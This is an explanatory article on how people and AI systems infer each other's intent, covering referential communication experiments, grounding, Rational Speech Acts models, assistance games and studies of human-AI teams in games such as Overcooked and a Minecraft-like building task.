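# Predicting human intent in human-AI collaboration, and where current models fall short

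## The problem of working out what a partner means, and how people solve it

In research on human-AI collaboration, intent prediction means working out what a person wants an AI system to understand or do when the person's words are ambiguous. Suppose a woman packing for a day out asks a household robot for the round basket with the lid, and the shelf holds two such baskets. The robot has to choose one before it can act. It may also have to guess what the basket is for, since a basket for sandwiches should be clean and one for wet towels need not be. Finally, it may have to predict what she would say if it asked her. Perhaps one of the baskets holds her sewing, and she would rather use a plastic bag than have the robot tip the sewing out.

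So the robot may have to infer a referent (the object she means), a purpose (what the request is for) and a preference (what she would want if asked). It can easily get one right and another wrong. For example, it might fetch the basket she meant but fill it with towels, or understand that she is going on a picnic but take the wrong basket. Because the word "intent" covers all three, it is easy to measure one and report the result as a finding about intent as a whole.

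Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* that accurate prediction of human intent is "critical" if AI agents are to be effective partners for people. They attribute the limits of large vision-language models (AI models that take images and text as input and produce text) to an inability to model common ground, meaning what partners know, believe and assume together, and take each other to know. These two claims need separate evidence, because partnership might depend on predicting intent even if current models fail at it for a different reason, such as misreading images.

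Much of the evidence comes from tasks about objects, because success is easier to score. If somebody asks an assistant to make a letter friendlier, two sensible judges can disagree about whether the result is what the writer meant. If somebody describes one basket out of a dozen or so, the experimenter has chosen the target beforehand and can score every attempt by people and machines on the same scale. The same object can also come up again later, which shows whether the partners have learned anything from each other. Ambiguity arises naturally in these tasks. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, a person working with an AI partner had to type that "there are two baskets that fit the description" and ask for more details.

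The drawback of a picture-matching task is that both partners know its purpose in advance, and it leaves hardly any room for preference. Failure is therefore more informative than success. An assistant that cannot find the basket its partner means cannot help with the picnic, but one that finds it every time may still not know what a picnic involves.

### The matching task

The psychologists Robert Krauss and Sam Glucksberg devised the standard test in the 1960s. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) gave it the form that the basket experiment still follows closely. Two students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same 12 figures on cards, but in a different order. The director described her cards one at a time, and the matcher had to put his own into the same order. Both could talk as much as they needed. Each pair did six trials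 with the same figures, and the experimenters put the cards into new random orders between trials.

The cards showed tangrams, black silhouettes that combine the same seven geometric pieces in different ways. Tangrams suited the task because they have no standard names. In a pilot run with six common animals, many directors simply said that number 4 was the zebra, which tested little beyond whether the partner knew English. In the main experiment, different people saw the same tangram as an ice skater, a ballerina, and a person leaning left with a tail. A matcher who hears "the ballerina" therefore has to work out how this particular director is seeing the shape at that moment.

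Baskets serve the same purpose in a different way. Everyone has a word for them, but it fits all of them equally well. One human pair in the 2026 experiment, typing to each other online, came to call a basket the "scary rodent". They considered several proposals over the first two rounds and settled on a name by the third, with the matcher contributing some of the words. They finished all four rounds in 28 minutes (the average session took about an hour) and made two errors, both in round one. The phrase is a poor description of a basket out of context, so we need to explain how it came to work for these two people.

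### Proposing, accepting and amending a description

In John Searle's 1969 account of reference, a speaker who wants to refer to a dog produces an expression and intends it to pick out the dog for the listener. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) cites this older view as the simple answer to how reference works. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call this way of thinking the literary model because it treats speakers as if they were writing for distant readers. In this model, the speaker produces a complete noun phrase and controls the whole process, while the listener only understands or fails to understand.

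Recorded talk is messier. People start with "what's-his-name" and supply the name afterwards, or they give a description in pieces and wait for a "yeah" after each one. In one exchange that Wilkes-Gibbs noted down, a speaker hesitated over what a tree had ("uh, uh"), the listener suggested "tentworms", and the speaker confirmed it, so it is hard to say that the speaker alone made the reference.

Psychologists use the term grounding for the exchange of evidence by which partners establish that one has understood the other. In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) give the example of Alan, who says "my dogs" to Barbara and means his feet. The two have to reach the mutual belief that this is what he means. Alan should also speak when he thinks Barbara is attending and trying to understand, and Barbara should give him evidence that she is. Without this coordination, Clark and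 Brennan argue, the two cannot properly update their common ground.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs break the process into steps. The speaker first presents a description. He assumes that his partner is listening and understands the words, that she can see the object as something the description fits, and that the description and their common ground together leave only one candidate. Any of these assumptions can fail, and listeners respond differently to each failure. If she missed the words, she can say "What?" If she rejects his way of seeing the object, she can say "That's a toy, not a dog." If she accepts the description but it fits more than one object, she can ask "Which one?", and the robot in front of the shelf has this last problem.

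If she finds nothing wrong, she accepts. She can do it aloud, with "okay" or "right", or she can just let the next piece of talk begin, which both of them understand as acceptance. If she does find something wrong, one of them has to change the description. Write $x_i$ for the version currently on the table. The next version is one of

$$x_{i+1} \in \{\, x_i',\;\; x_i + y_i,\;\; z_i \,\}$$

where $x_i'$ is a repair of the old wording, $y_i$ is an addition to it, and $z_i$ is a fresh description that throws the old one out. The partners judge the new version in the same way and go round again until they have one that both accept.

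Either partner can add to a description. One director described a figure as a guy reading, with his book to the left, and the matcher asked "kind of standing up?" before she took the card, so they agreed on a standing reader. Replacing a description is bolder, because the matcher needs her own hypothesis about what the director is looking at. When a director struggled to describe somebody carrying something like an upside-down hat, his matcher asked whether he meant the guy pointing to the left. He laughed and agreed, and he used her description on the next trial. The "scary rodent" pair built their phrase similarly, with the matcher's words in it. The director's way of seeing the basket changed as the matcher came to understand him, which matters for any theory that treats intent as complete in the speaker's head before the listener decodes it.

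The loop ends when both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", so how well the listener must understand depends on the purpose of the conversation. A guest who needs to drive to the speaker's house tonight will listen to the directions far more carefully than a guest who asked where the speaker lives to start a conversation. Zeng and colleagues contrast air traffic control, where safety is at stake, with chat in a checkout line.

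Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs acknowledge a weakness in this arrangement. A listener who rejects a description risks offending the speaker or looking slow, and she lengthens the conversation. So she has reasons to say "okay" while still unsure and hope that things will become clear later. The directors acted as though they knew this. In the first trial, the talk continued after an acceptance on 35% of placements, with checks such as "You've got that one, right?" By the sixth trial, this had fallen to 5%.

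### What eight pairs did over six trials

Eight pairs of Stanford undergraduates completed six trials in about 25 minutes and placed only 2% of the figures wrongly. The sample is small, but the pairs made 576 placements between them, and almost every aspect of how they talked changed greatly across the trials.

| Measure in the tangram task | Trial 1 | Trial 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
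| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Placements with one description and a simple acceptance | 18% | 84% |
| Placements where the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |
| Placements where the matcher offered an addition for the director to confirm | 37% | 2% |
| Placements where the matcher replaced the description | 10% | 0% |

The wording changed in kind as well as in length, from describing a figure to naming it. On the first trial, one director said that a figure looked like a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. On the second, he said "the person ice skating that has two arms?" in a questioning tone, and from the fourth trial on he called it "the ice skater". Across all pairs, directors described every figure on trial 1 and never opened with a definite phrase such as "the skater", because they could not yet assume that the matcher saw a skater. On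 later trials, 89% of their opening statements identified the figure with a definite phrase.

They also came to describe what the figures looked like instead of listing their parts. At first, they described 42% of figures with a likeness ("a candle that's burning") followed by a list of parts (a diamond on top, something sticking out to the left). By the last trial, 77% of references used a likeness alone. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs suggest that a likeness takes less effort to agree on, because partners who accept "candle" accept the parts along with it and don't have to agree on each one.

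The shrinking choice of cards does not fully explain why directors used fewer words. They did use fewer toward the end of each trial, and once eleven cards are down, "the last one" is enough. But the choice shrinks equally fast on every trial, so if it were the only cause, the word count would fall at the same rate each time. Instead, it fell by 4.6 words per position on trial 1, 1.0 on trial 2 and 0.4 on trial 6. Some of that flattening must be a floor effect, since a director who uses eight words has little left to cut. But the fall also shrank relative to the average description. Over the eleven steps from first card to last, it amounted to more than the average length on trial 1 and only about half of it on trial 6. By then the descriptions came from what the partners had agreed earlier, and it no longer made much difference which cards were left.

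### Why a bad first description can be the efficient one

Paul Grice, the philosopher whose work underlies much of this field, proposed that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, and that they do so by following certain maxims. Zeng and colleagues paraphrase his maxim of quantity as "say enough but not too much". A writer can apply this while drafting, but a speaker often cannot tell what is enough until the partner reacts.

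In traditional theories of effort, speakers look for the shortest phrase that will single out the object. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed instead that speakers and listeners minimize the work they both do from the first attempt at a reference until they have accepted it. They call this the principle of least collaborative effort. It explains why speakers knowingly offer inadequate descriptions, which the older theories cannot explain. A speaker may be short of time, or his description may be so complicated that it is easier to take in by instalments. He may also have no idea which way of seeing a figure will make sense to his partner, in which case trying one and letting her correct it takes them both less work than perfecting the phrase first.

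The same principle applies to the matcher. When a description was unclear, matchers mostly asked about the specific part they had not understood. A question like "Putting a shoe on?" shows the director which part that is, whereas "What?" takes almost no effort to say but gives him almost no information.

How much effort a question takes depends on the medium. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs discuss a 1985 study by Philip Cohen in which one person instructed another in assembling a water pump, either by telephone or by typed messages. Instructors on the telephone were more likely to have their partner explicitly identify a part before they went on. People who typed could not interrupt with the same timing or use intonation, and they apparently adapted to that. Since people type much of what they ask of AI systems, the typed basket dialogues are a fairer standard of comparison than the spoken tangram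 conversations, which slightly favor the human partners.

### Agreements about words

Partners who refer to an object repeatedly tend to settle on the same words for it, a habit known as lexical entrainment. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark studied why in *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation* (1996), using three experiments in which a director described pictures of everyday objects for a partner to match. When the set included several shoes, the director had to be specific and might say "the loafer". Once the loafer was the only shoe left, directors often kept using that term even though "the shoe" would have been enough. They were more likely to do so if the pair had used the term many times, and less likely if they now had a new partner.

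A speaker who considered only the objects in view would not behave like this, because "loafer" is more specific than those objects require, and arguably a small breach of the maxim of quantity. Brennan and Clark attribute the behavior to a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between these particular partners on how to see the object and what to call it. Keeping to the agreed term is easy for both, and dropping it might make the partner wonder whether the director now means something else. A pact differs from a convention, which belongs to a whole language community and doesn't depend on the conversation. People simplify their pacts over time and abandon them when a new set of objects makes the old term useless.

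Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe how agreements of this sort accumulate. Each time the partners accept that one of them has understood, that understanding becomes part of what they share, and the speaker draws on it in designing the next reference. Some of what they share is about the conversation itself. A few of the tangram directors identified a figure as the one they had got confused on last time. Forty years later, a pair in the basket experiment who were stuck on two very similar baskets fell back on "the one we worked hard on last time", a description that an outsider could not resolve from even a sharp picture of the basket.

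"Scary rodent" is a pact in this sense. It is short because the partners spent two rounds working toward it, and someone who saw only the final phrase would badly underestimate how much information it depends on.

### Hearing everything and still missing the referent

In *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested whether a silent listener with access to the words and the history does as well as the matcher. They gave other people the same figures and let them hear everything the director and matcher said, but not speak to either. The matchers, who were the addressees, placed the figures more accurately than the overhearers, although overhearers who listened from the start improved over the rounds. Another group, who began listening after the early rounds, did worse than those who had heard everything.

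Overhearers who started listening late were less accurate because they had missed the negotiation, as one would expect if later descriptions depend on earlier agreements. Those who heard every word still did worse than the matcher, which missing history cannot explain.

Overhearers probably did worse because a director stops explaining when the matcher is satisfied. If the matcher sees the skater at once, the director moves on, and an overhearer who sees a ballerina has no way to ask for more explanation. Zeng and colleagues also attribute the result to matchers being able to ground the meaning interactively, which overhearers could not do. Clark and Krych (2004) count grounding among the clearest evidence that speaking is a bilateral process, in which the listener helps shape what the speaker says. Overhearers may also have had less at stake and tried less hard. Lower effort would not obviously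 explain why they improved from round to round, but it could still account for part of the gap.

Still, those who followed the talk from the start improved, which suggests that people can learn something about how two strangers see an object just by listening to them.

### Do partners model each other's minds?

So far this section has used one school's terms, such as mutual belief and agreement. Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod's *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (2004) offers an explanation that requires less mental work. Hearing a word makes it easier to produce, an effect psychologists call priming, and the same is true of sentence structures and ways of thinking about a scene. If partners prime each other turn after turn, they will gradually come to use the same words and picture the situation in the same way, without either keeping track of what the other knows. Expressions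 that recur become routines. In this account, people do reason about a partner's knowledge, but mainly when something has gone wrong and the automatic process cannot fix it.

On this reading, the basket pair kept saying "scary rodent" because the phrase was fresh in both their minds. Clark's school would say that each partner used it because they believed the other had accepted it. Both accounts predict that the pair will use the phrase again in round four, so repetition alone cannot show which is right.

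Varying the feedback speakers get is one way to test whether priming alone explains why they shorten repeated descriptions. Krauss and Weinheimer found in the 1960s that speakers shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could speak in return, and that people talking into a tape recorder shortened them less. Speakers prime themselves just as well when talking to a tape recorder, but they get no sign that a shorter version will be understood, and this sign seems to be what lets them shorten. The finding counts against priming as the whole explanation of shortening, but leaves open whether priming explains which words speakers keep.

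A change of partner is the other obvious test. If priming explains word choice, speakers should keep saying "the loafer" to whoever comes next, but Brennan and Clark found that speakers held on to their old terms less with somebody new. Horton and Gerrig offer another explanation in *The impact of memory demands on audience design during language production*. They argue that important parts of audience design, the tailoring of an utterance to a particular listener, emerge from ordinary memory, with no special machinery for representing other minds. A familiar partner can remind the speaker of the words used with her, but a new partner does not, so the speaker falls back on "shoe". In their own experiment, one director worked with two separate matchers over several rounds, so the director had to remember what went with whom. If they are right, partner-specific behaviour does not show that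 the speaker has a theory of that partner.

Some inferences are harder to get from memory and priming. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, point out that listeners often reach a single reading only by assuming that the speaker designed the utterance so that they could. Suppose the woman in the example of the two lidded baskets asks a friend instead of a robot. The friend can reason that the woman would have said more if she had thought there was any doubt, so she has probably forgotten one of the baskets or means the one they both used last week. The friend is reasoning about how the woman expects a listener to understand her words, and can do this the first time the question comes up.

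The most defensible view is probably a mixed one, in which people rely on habit and memory for much of routine conversation and reason about their partner when a description is new, when it fits two things, or when the partner has plainly misunderstood. Researchers don't yet know when people switch from one to the other, and the answer affects what to expect of machines. A language model that receives the whole conversation as input already has the words it needs to repeat its partner's descriptions. If Pickering and Garrod are broadly right, such a model could handle routine exchanges with no representation of its partner at all and would fail mainly when a misunderstanding needs repair. If Clark and his colleagues are right, the model should fail sooner, because it would repeat the agreed words but cannot identify which of them its partner no longer needs.

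## Inferring intent as a calculation, and what it is worth to a team

A friend who decides that the woman would have said more if she had seen any doubt is comparing what she said with what she could have said. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) turned that comparison into a short calculation. Researchers now call the family of models that grew out of it Rational Speech Acts. The calculation has three layers, each using the one below it.

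At the bottom is a literal listener, who knows what the words mean and nothing else. When a word fits several objects, this listener gives each of them the same probability. If $|w|$ is the number of objects in view that the word $w$ fits, the probability of object $o$ is

$$L_0(o \mid w) = \begin{cases} 1/|w| & \text{if } w \text{ fits } o \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Real listeners are cleverer than this. The literal listener exists only in the speaker's imagination, where she tries out her words before she says them. She weighs how well a word would lead him to the right object against what it costs her to say it:

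$$S_1(w \mid o) \propto \exp\{\alpha\,[\log L_0(o \mid w) - D(w)]\}$$

The logarithm measures informativeness. It is zero when the word fits only the target, and it falls as the word fits more objects. $D(w)$ is a penalty for using the word, which might depend on its length. Subtracting it from the logarithm expresses Grice's maxim about saying enough but not too much. The rationality parameter $\alpha$ controls how strictly the speaker follows her preferences. When $\alpha$ is small, she picks almost at random among the words that fit, and when it is large, she nearly always picks the best one.

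The top layer is a listener who hears the word and works out which object would have led this speaker to say it. By Bayes' rule,

$$L_1(o \mid w) = \frac{S_1(w \mid o)\,P(o)}{\sum_{o'} S_1(w \mid o')\,P(o')}$$

where the prior $P(o)$ is the probability that she would mean object $o$, before she has said anything.

### Three baskets and three words

Suppose the shelf holds a round basket without a lid (basket 1), a round basket with a lid (basket 2) and a square basket with a lid (basket 3). The woman may say one of three words, "round", "lid" or "square". If $\alpha$ is 1 and all words cost the same, as in Frank and Goodman's experiment, the speaker formula reduces to $1/|w|$, rescaled so that the probabilities for each basket add up to 1.

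| Basket she means | She says "round" | She says "lid" | She says "square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: round, no lid | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: round, with lid | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3: square, with lid | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The listener reads down a column. A speaker who means basket 1 can only say "round", while one who means basket 2 would say it half the time. With equal priors, the odds are therefore 1 to 1/2, so "round" gives basket 1 a probability of 2/3 and basket 2 a probability of 1/3. The literal listener would give each a probability of 1/2. The same steps give basket 2 a probability of 3/5 after "lid", and "square" leaves only one possible basket.

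The answer depends on the words she could have used but didn't, so it is only as good as the listener's list of those words. If the list gains a fourth word, "open", that fits only basket 1, somebody who means basket 1 would say "open" two times in three and "round" one time in three. A listener who hears "round" should then put 0.6 on basket 2, even though the baskets and the meaning of "round" haven't changed. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) gets the same numbers from a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, where "blue" favors the blue square because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". Outside the laboratory, nobody gives a robot this list, and a robot that is wrong about its partner's vocabulary can do the arithmetic perfectly and still fetch the wrong basket.

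The prior can also reverse the answer. In the three-word version, basket 2 is the more likely answer if its prior probability is more than twice that of basket 1, perhaps because the woman has just been looking at basket 2.

To see whether people reason like this, Frank and Goodman recruited 745 participants online and showed each of them three objects that varied in two features, such as color and shape. Each participant bet by dividing a stake of 100 among the possible answers. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. Another heard a word such as "blue" and bet on which object the speaker meant. A third group also bet on the object, but knew only that the speaker had used an unfamiliar word. The researchers used this group's bets as the prior, since they measured how much each object stood out regardless of the word.

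The speakers' bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98. The unknown-word group's bets alone correlated only weakly with the listeners' bets (0.19), but when Frank and Goodman multiplied them by the speaker term, the correlation rose to 0.99. Part of that fit comes from easy cases, where the word rules an object in or out and the model predicts 0 or 100. Without those cases, the correlation was 0.87, still high for such a simple model. But the model took its prior from the unknown-word group's bets, and a machine would have to get one from somewhere else.

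### What this partner means by "round"

Now suppose the woman has been calling basket 2 "the round one" for several rounds, perhaps because neither partner corrected an early slip. From this history, the listener estimates that she says "round" with probability 0.9 when she means basket 2 and 0.1 when she means basket 1. These numbers replace the "round" column in the table, and with equal priors, basket 2 now has a probability of 0.9. An overhearer who joined late would still use the first table and guess basket 1.

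Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, explain how a listener could arrive at such numbers. Their model, called CHAI, drops the assumption that speaker and listener share one fixed dictionary. Each partner $k$ has a private system of meanings $\phi_k$, which the listener can't see and has to infer. Above all the partners stands $\Theta$, the listener's belief about what people in the community generally mean. After a set of exchanges $D_k$ with partner $k$, the listener updates both levels together:

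$$P(\phi_k, \Theta \mid D_k) \propto P(D_k \mid \phi_k)\,P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)\,P(\Theta)$$

The first factor on the right is the Rational Speech Acts calculation, repeated for each dictionary the partner might have. It gives the probability that she would have spoken as she did if she were using that dictionary. The other two factors keep the listener's interpretation closer to ordinary usage when there is little evidence. Older exchanges count for less. In the simulations, each trial back multiplies an exchange's weight by 0.8, so one from three trials earlier counts about half as much as the latest.

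Each new partner gets a new $\phi$, drawn from the community level, so the listener's probability for basket 1 returns to near the original 2/3. People behave similarly. In data that Hawkins and colleagues take from Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, speakers who had worked with one listener for six rounds went back to long descriptions when a newcomer replaced that listener, and then shortened them again. But if partner after partner uses "round" for basket 2, $\Theta$ itself shifts, and the listener starts to expect strangers to use the word that way too.

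The model also predicts that descriptions get shorter as the speaker becomes more certain of what her words mean to her partner. In one simulation, she starts out thinking that each of two words has a 55% chance of meaning the target to him and a 45% chance of meaning the other object, so one word alone would mislead him 45% of the time. If she says both, the chance that both point to the wrong object is only about 20%. About half the time the two words contradict each other and he learns nothing, but the model treats a false belief as much worse than that. So at first she often uses both words. Each success raises her confidence in both, until the second is no longer worth the effort of saying. Over 1,000 simulated pairs, the average description fell from about 1.5 words to about 1.

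Early mistakes are awkward for such pairs because each partner learns something different from them. The listener learns which object the speaker meant, and the speaker learns how the listener understood her word. Each then adjusts toward the other's meaning, and they need later exchanges to settle on one of the two meanings.

Hawkins and colleagues consider priming too weak to explain all this, and they too cite Krauss and Weinheimer's work on feedback. But CHAI describes what a good inference would conclude, and they say it does not compete with accounts of the mental process. The ordinary memory processes Horton and Gerrig describe might produce nearly the same answers without computing a posterior over what anyone's words mean.

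### When to act and when to ask

A probability of 2/3 does not tell the robot whether to reach for the basket. For that it needs costs. Let $p$ be the probability of the likeliest basket, $C$ the cost of fetching the wrong one, and $q$ the cost of a question that settles the matter. Acting costs $(1-p)C$ on average, so the robot should ask when

$$(1-p)\,C > q$$

Suppose a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and a question a penalty of 0.2. Without the history, the expected penalty for acting is 1/3, so the robot should ask. The history lowers it to 0.1, so the robot should act. Asking and acting are equally good when the robot's guess has a 0.8 probability of being right.

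That point depends heavily on the costs. If the wrong basket holds her sewing and the robot is about to tip it out, a mistake might cost 5, and the robot should ask even when it is 0.9 sure. This puts numbers on the idea from Clark's work that partners need to understand each other only well enough for their current purposes. The robot might also misunderstand her answer. If that would happen one time in five, asking costs 0.2 for the question plus 0.2 for the errors, so a robot that is 2/3 sure does better to guess. If the shelf is close and the baskets are light, the robot may be able to avoid the choice by bringing both.

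The rule works only if the probabilities are sound, and a mistaken model of a partner can be worse than none. Suppose the robot has mixed up two people, and someone else called basket 2 "the round one". The robot is then 90% confident in basket 2 when the probability should be 1/3, so it doesn't ask the question that would have exposed the error.

### From objects to goals

The hidden quantity need not be an object. If $g$ stands for a goal, the robot can treat everything its partner does as evidence about $g$, along with everything she says. In simplified form, with $a_t$ for her action, $u_t$ for her words and $s_t$ for the state of the world at step $t$,

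$$P(g \mid a_{1:T}, u_{1:T}) \propto P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)\,P(u_t \mid s_t, g)$$

Researchers call inferring a person's goal from their actions "inverse planning", because planning goes from a goal to actions. If someone walks toward the fridge, sandwiches become a more likely goal than wet towels, even though she has mentioned neither.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game for a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. A robot that sees its owner's morning routine should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Because the robot is scored on what she wants, it gains by learning what that is, and she gains by helping it learn, so teaching and learning don't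 have to be added to the rules as separate aims.

In their example, a human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. She makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she likes staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Over both turns, starting with two staples is worth $92(1-\theta)$, starting with two paperclips is worth $92\theta$, and starting with one of each is worth 51. Making one of each is therefore best whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a human acting alone would choose it only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

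People who know that a robot is watching have a reason to act differently from people who are just doing the job, and a robot that doesn't account for this will misread them. This extends Clark and Murphy's idea of audience design from language to actions.

A robot must also assume a level of rationality for its partner, much as a listener needs a value for $\alpha$. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot performed best when it assumed the human was moderately rational. It learned nothing from watching her if it assumed she acted randomly, and if it assumed she was perfectly rational, many goals predicted the same path, so she could not show which was hers.

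Solving these games exactly takes a lot of computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human already knows everything relevant, which let them reduce the computation by an exponential factor. In the larger games this made solvable, the human's best strategy still involved teaching, and the robot did better when it treated her actions as lessons.

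*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, CLIPS, that infers a person's goal from both her words and her movements. In a grid puzzle, a human and a robot need colored keys to open doors, and the human wants one of four gems. She starts to move and says, for example, "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. CLIPS constructs a joint plan for each gem and checks how well her movements fit it. A language model then scores how likely her sentence is as a summary of that plan. Only one red key helps on the route she seems to be taking, so the robot picks up that one. In another scene, she asks for one red key although her route needs two, and the robot fetches both.

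CLIPS leaves the robot's own actions out of the evidence it uses to infer the human's goal. If a robot that had not yet moved treated its inaction as part of the human's plan, it would conclude that her goal must be one she can reach without help.

Across 30 puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both a person's words and their movements. The average fell to 0.55 with words alone and 0.31 with movements alone. 100 human raters averaged 0.67. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023, received the rules and the final frame of each animation and averaged 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from a blind guess among four gems. Models have improved a great deal since, so the GPT-4V result is of historical interest. The comparison within CLIPS is still useful because it changes only the evidence.

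CLIPS had advantages that a household robot would lack, since it was given all the possible goals in advance and could check every one. It did not ask clarifying questions, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left to future work. In one scene with two red doors, it managed well without them by opening the door that led to both of the gems the person might want.

### Does modelling the partner make the team better?

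The work covered so far shows that a partner model can improve an inference, but not whether it improves a team's performance. The early evidence on that comes from a cooking game.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that an AI needs a model of people more when it cooperates with them than when it competes against them. Game-playing systems of the time could beat human experts at Go and StarCraft after practising mainly against AI opponents, because a competitive player does no worse when its opponent errs. In a cooperative game, an agent may choose a move worth 8 if its partner follows correctly, and get only 1 if she doesn't.

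*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* tested whether an agent works better with people if it trains with a model of how people play. The test used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver soup. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate people, using roughly 16 recorded games for each of five kitchens. They then trained one agent to work with this model and others to work only with AI partners. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two.

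In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained only with AI partners would only go one way round and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The agent trained with a human model could lead or follow. However, people learned the other agents' habits and kept out of their way, which raised those agents' scores. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why the human-model agent's advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. A respectable team score may therefore mean that only the human is anticipating their partner's moves.

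Inaccurate human models hurt performance here too. In the two kitchens without an advantage, the model imitated human play poorly. When the researchers gave a planning algorithm an imperfect human model, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse than a planner that ignored human habits. The algorithm did well only with an exact model of its partner, which will never be available for a person.

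The gains might instead come from variety, because a clumsy imitation of a human gets an agent into more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not exclude it. Later work gives the idea some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained on many different ways of coordinating. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 users scored higher on average with this agent than with an expert human partner, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.045). An agent prepared for many kinds of partner may need less information about its current partner.

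An AI partner has to be ready for what people like, as well as how they move. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. Her AI partner, trained with a varied set of skilled players, put onions in her tomato soup, which made it worthless. Those players had all been trying to score well, and none simply preferred tomatoes.

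### Building a house without the blueprint

*Overcooked* agents are given the team's goal, but the assistant in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) has to infer it. A player builds a house in a Minecraft-like world from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, too many to check one by one as CLIPS does. The system instead trains a network to predict the player's next action and the block that belongs at each location. It then searches through possible futures, as chess programs do, using those predictions in place of the blueprint.

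Much of the difficulty is in inferring the goal, as results with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, show. PPO built houses easily when it knew the goal, but the basic version was no help when it didn't. Most of its early guesses put blocks in the wrong place and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

The table compares the new assistant with one the researchers fine-tuned to imitate a human expert. The first two columns of numbers come from simulated players, and the ratings come from a study with 16 people.

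| Assistant | Player's building actions per house | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The 16 people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When the walls were too high and the player broke a block or two, AssistanceZero broke the rest of the extra blocks without needing an explanation.

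The gap between 1.7 and 3.1 can't be credited entirely to modelling the partner, because the two assistants also learned differently. The imitator had only a handful of sessions with an expert to copy, while the other practised at length against a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the algorithm fixed and trying eight versions of the simulated human. The two versions that assumed people build almost optimally were by far the worst at predicting what real players did. They also produced the worst assistants when the researchers tested each assistant with all eight simulated humans. The best assistants came from versions that combined imitation of real players with some planning, and these versions also built at about human speed. The quality of the human model therefore matters, at least in simulation, but the study with real people included only one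 of the eight assistants.

### When the person does the modelling

With chatbots, the best evidence so far concerns how well people infer what their partner knows, rather than how well the AI does. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) had 667 people solve reasoning problems with and without an AI model. It estimated each person's skill alone and with AI separately, adjusting for the difficulty of each problem. Performance rose by 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 23 with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. People who were better at inferring what others know and adapting to it did better with the AI, but no better by themselves. The quality of the AI's responses also varied as the same person's perspective-taking changed from moment to moment.

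This supports the general idea that a team does better when one member models their partner. But here the human was modelling the machine, and Riedl and Weidmann did not test whether a chatbot that modelled its user better would raise the score. They also observed people's perspective-taking rather than assigning it, so a related trait, such as care in writing, could explain part of the link. The moment-to-moment result makes a fixed trait less likely to explain all of it, since that result compares the same person at different moments.

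*ChatBench* gives a reason to expect that the machine's side matters too. It turned 396 questions from a standard multiple-choice test into conversations between users and two language models. A model's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of user and model together. The exchange itself affects the result, and misunderstood intent is only one possible reason. Users may also leave out half the question or distrust a correct answer.

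In an earlier project, *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2022) built agents that infer team members' beliefs from the messages they exchange, and tested them on data from 145 people in 29 teams. They concluded that such an agent could suggest interventions that would help a team perform better than its human members do alone. But the teams in the data were all human, so this is a forecast of the agent's effect, not a measurement.

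### Where the benefit should be small

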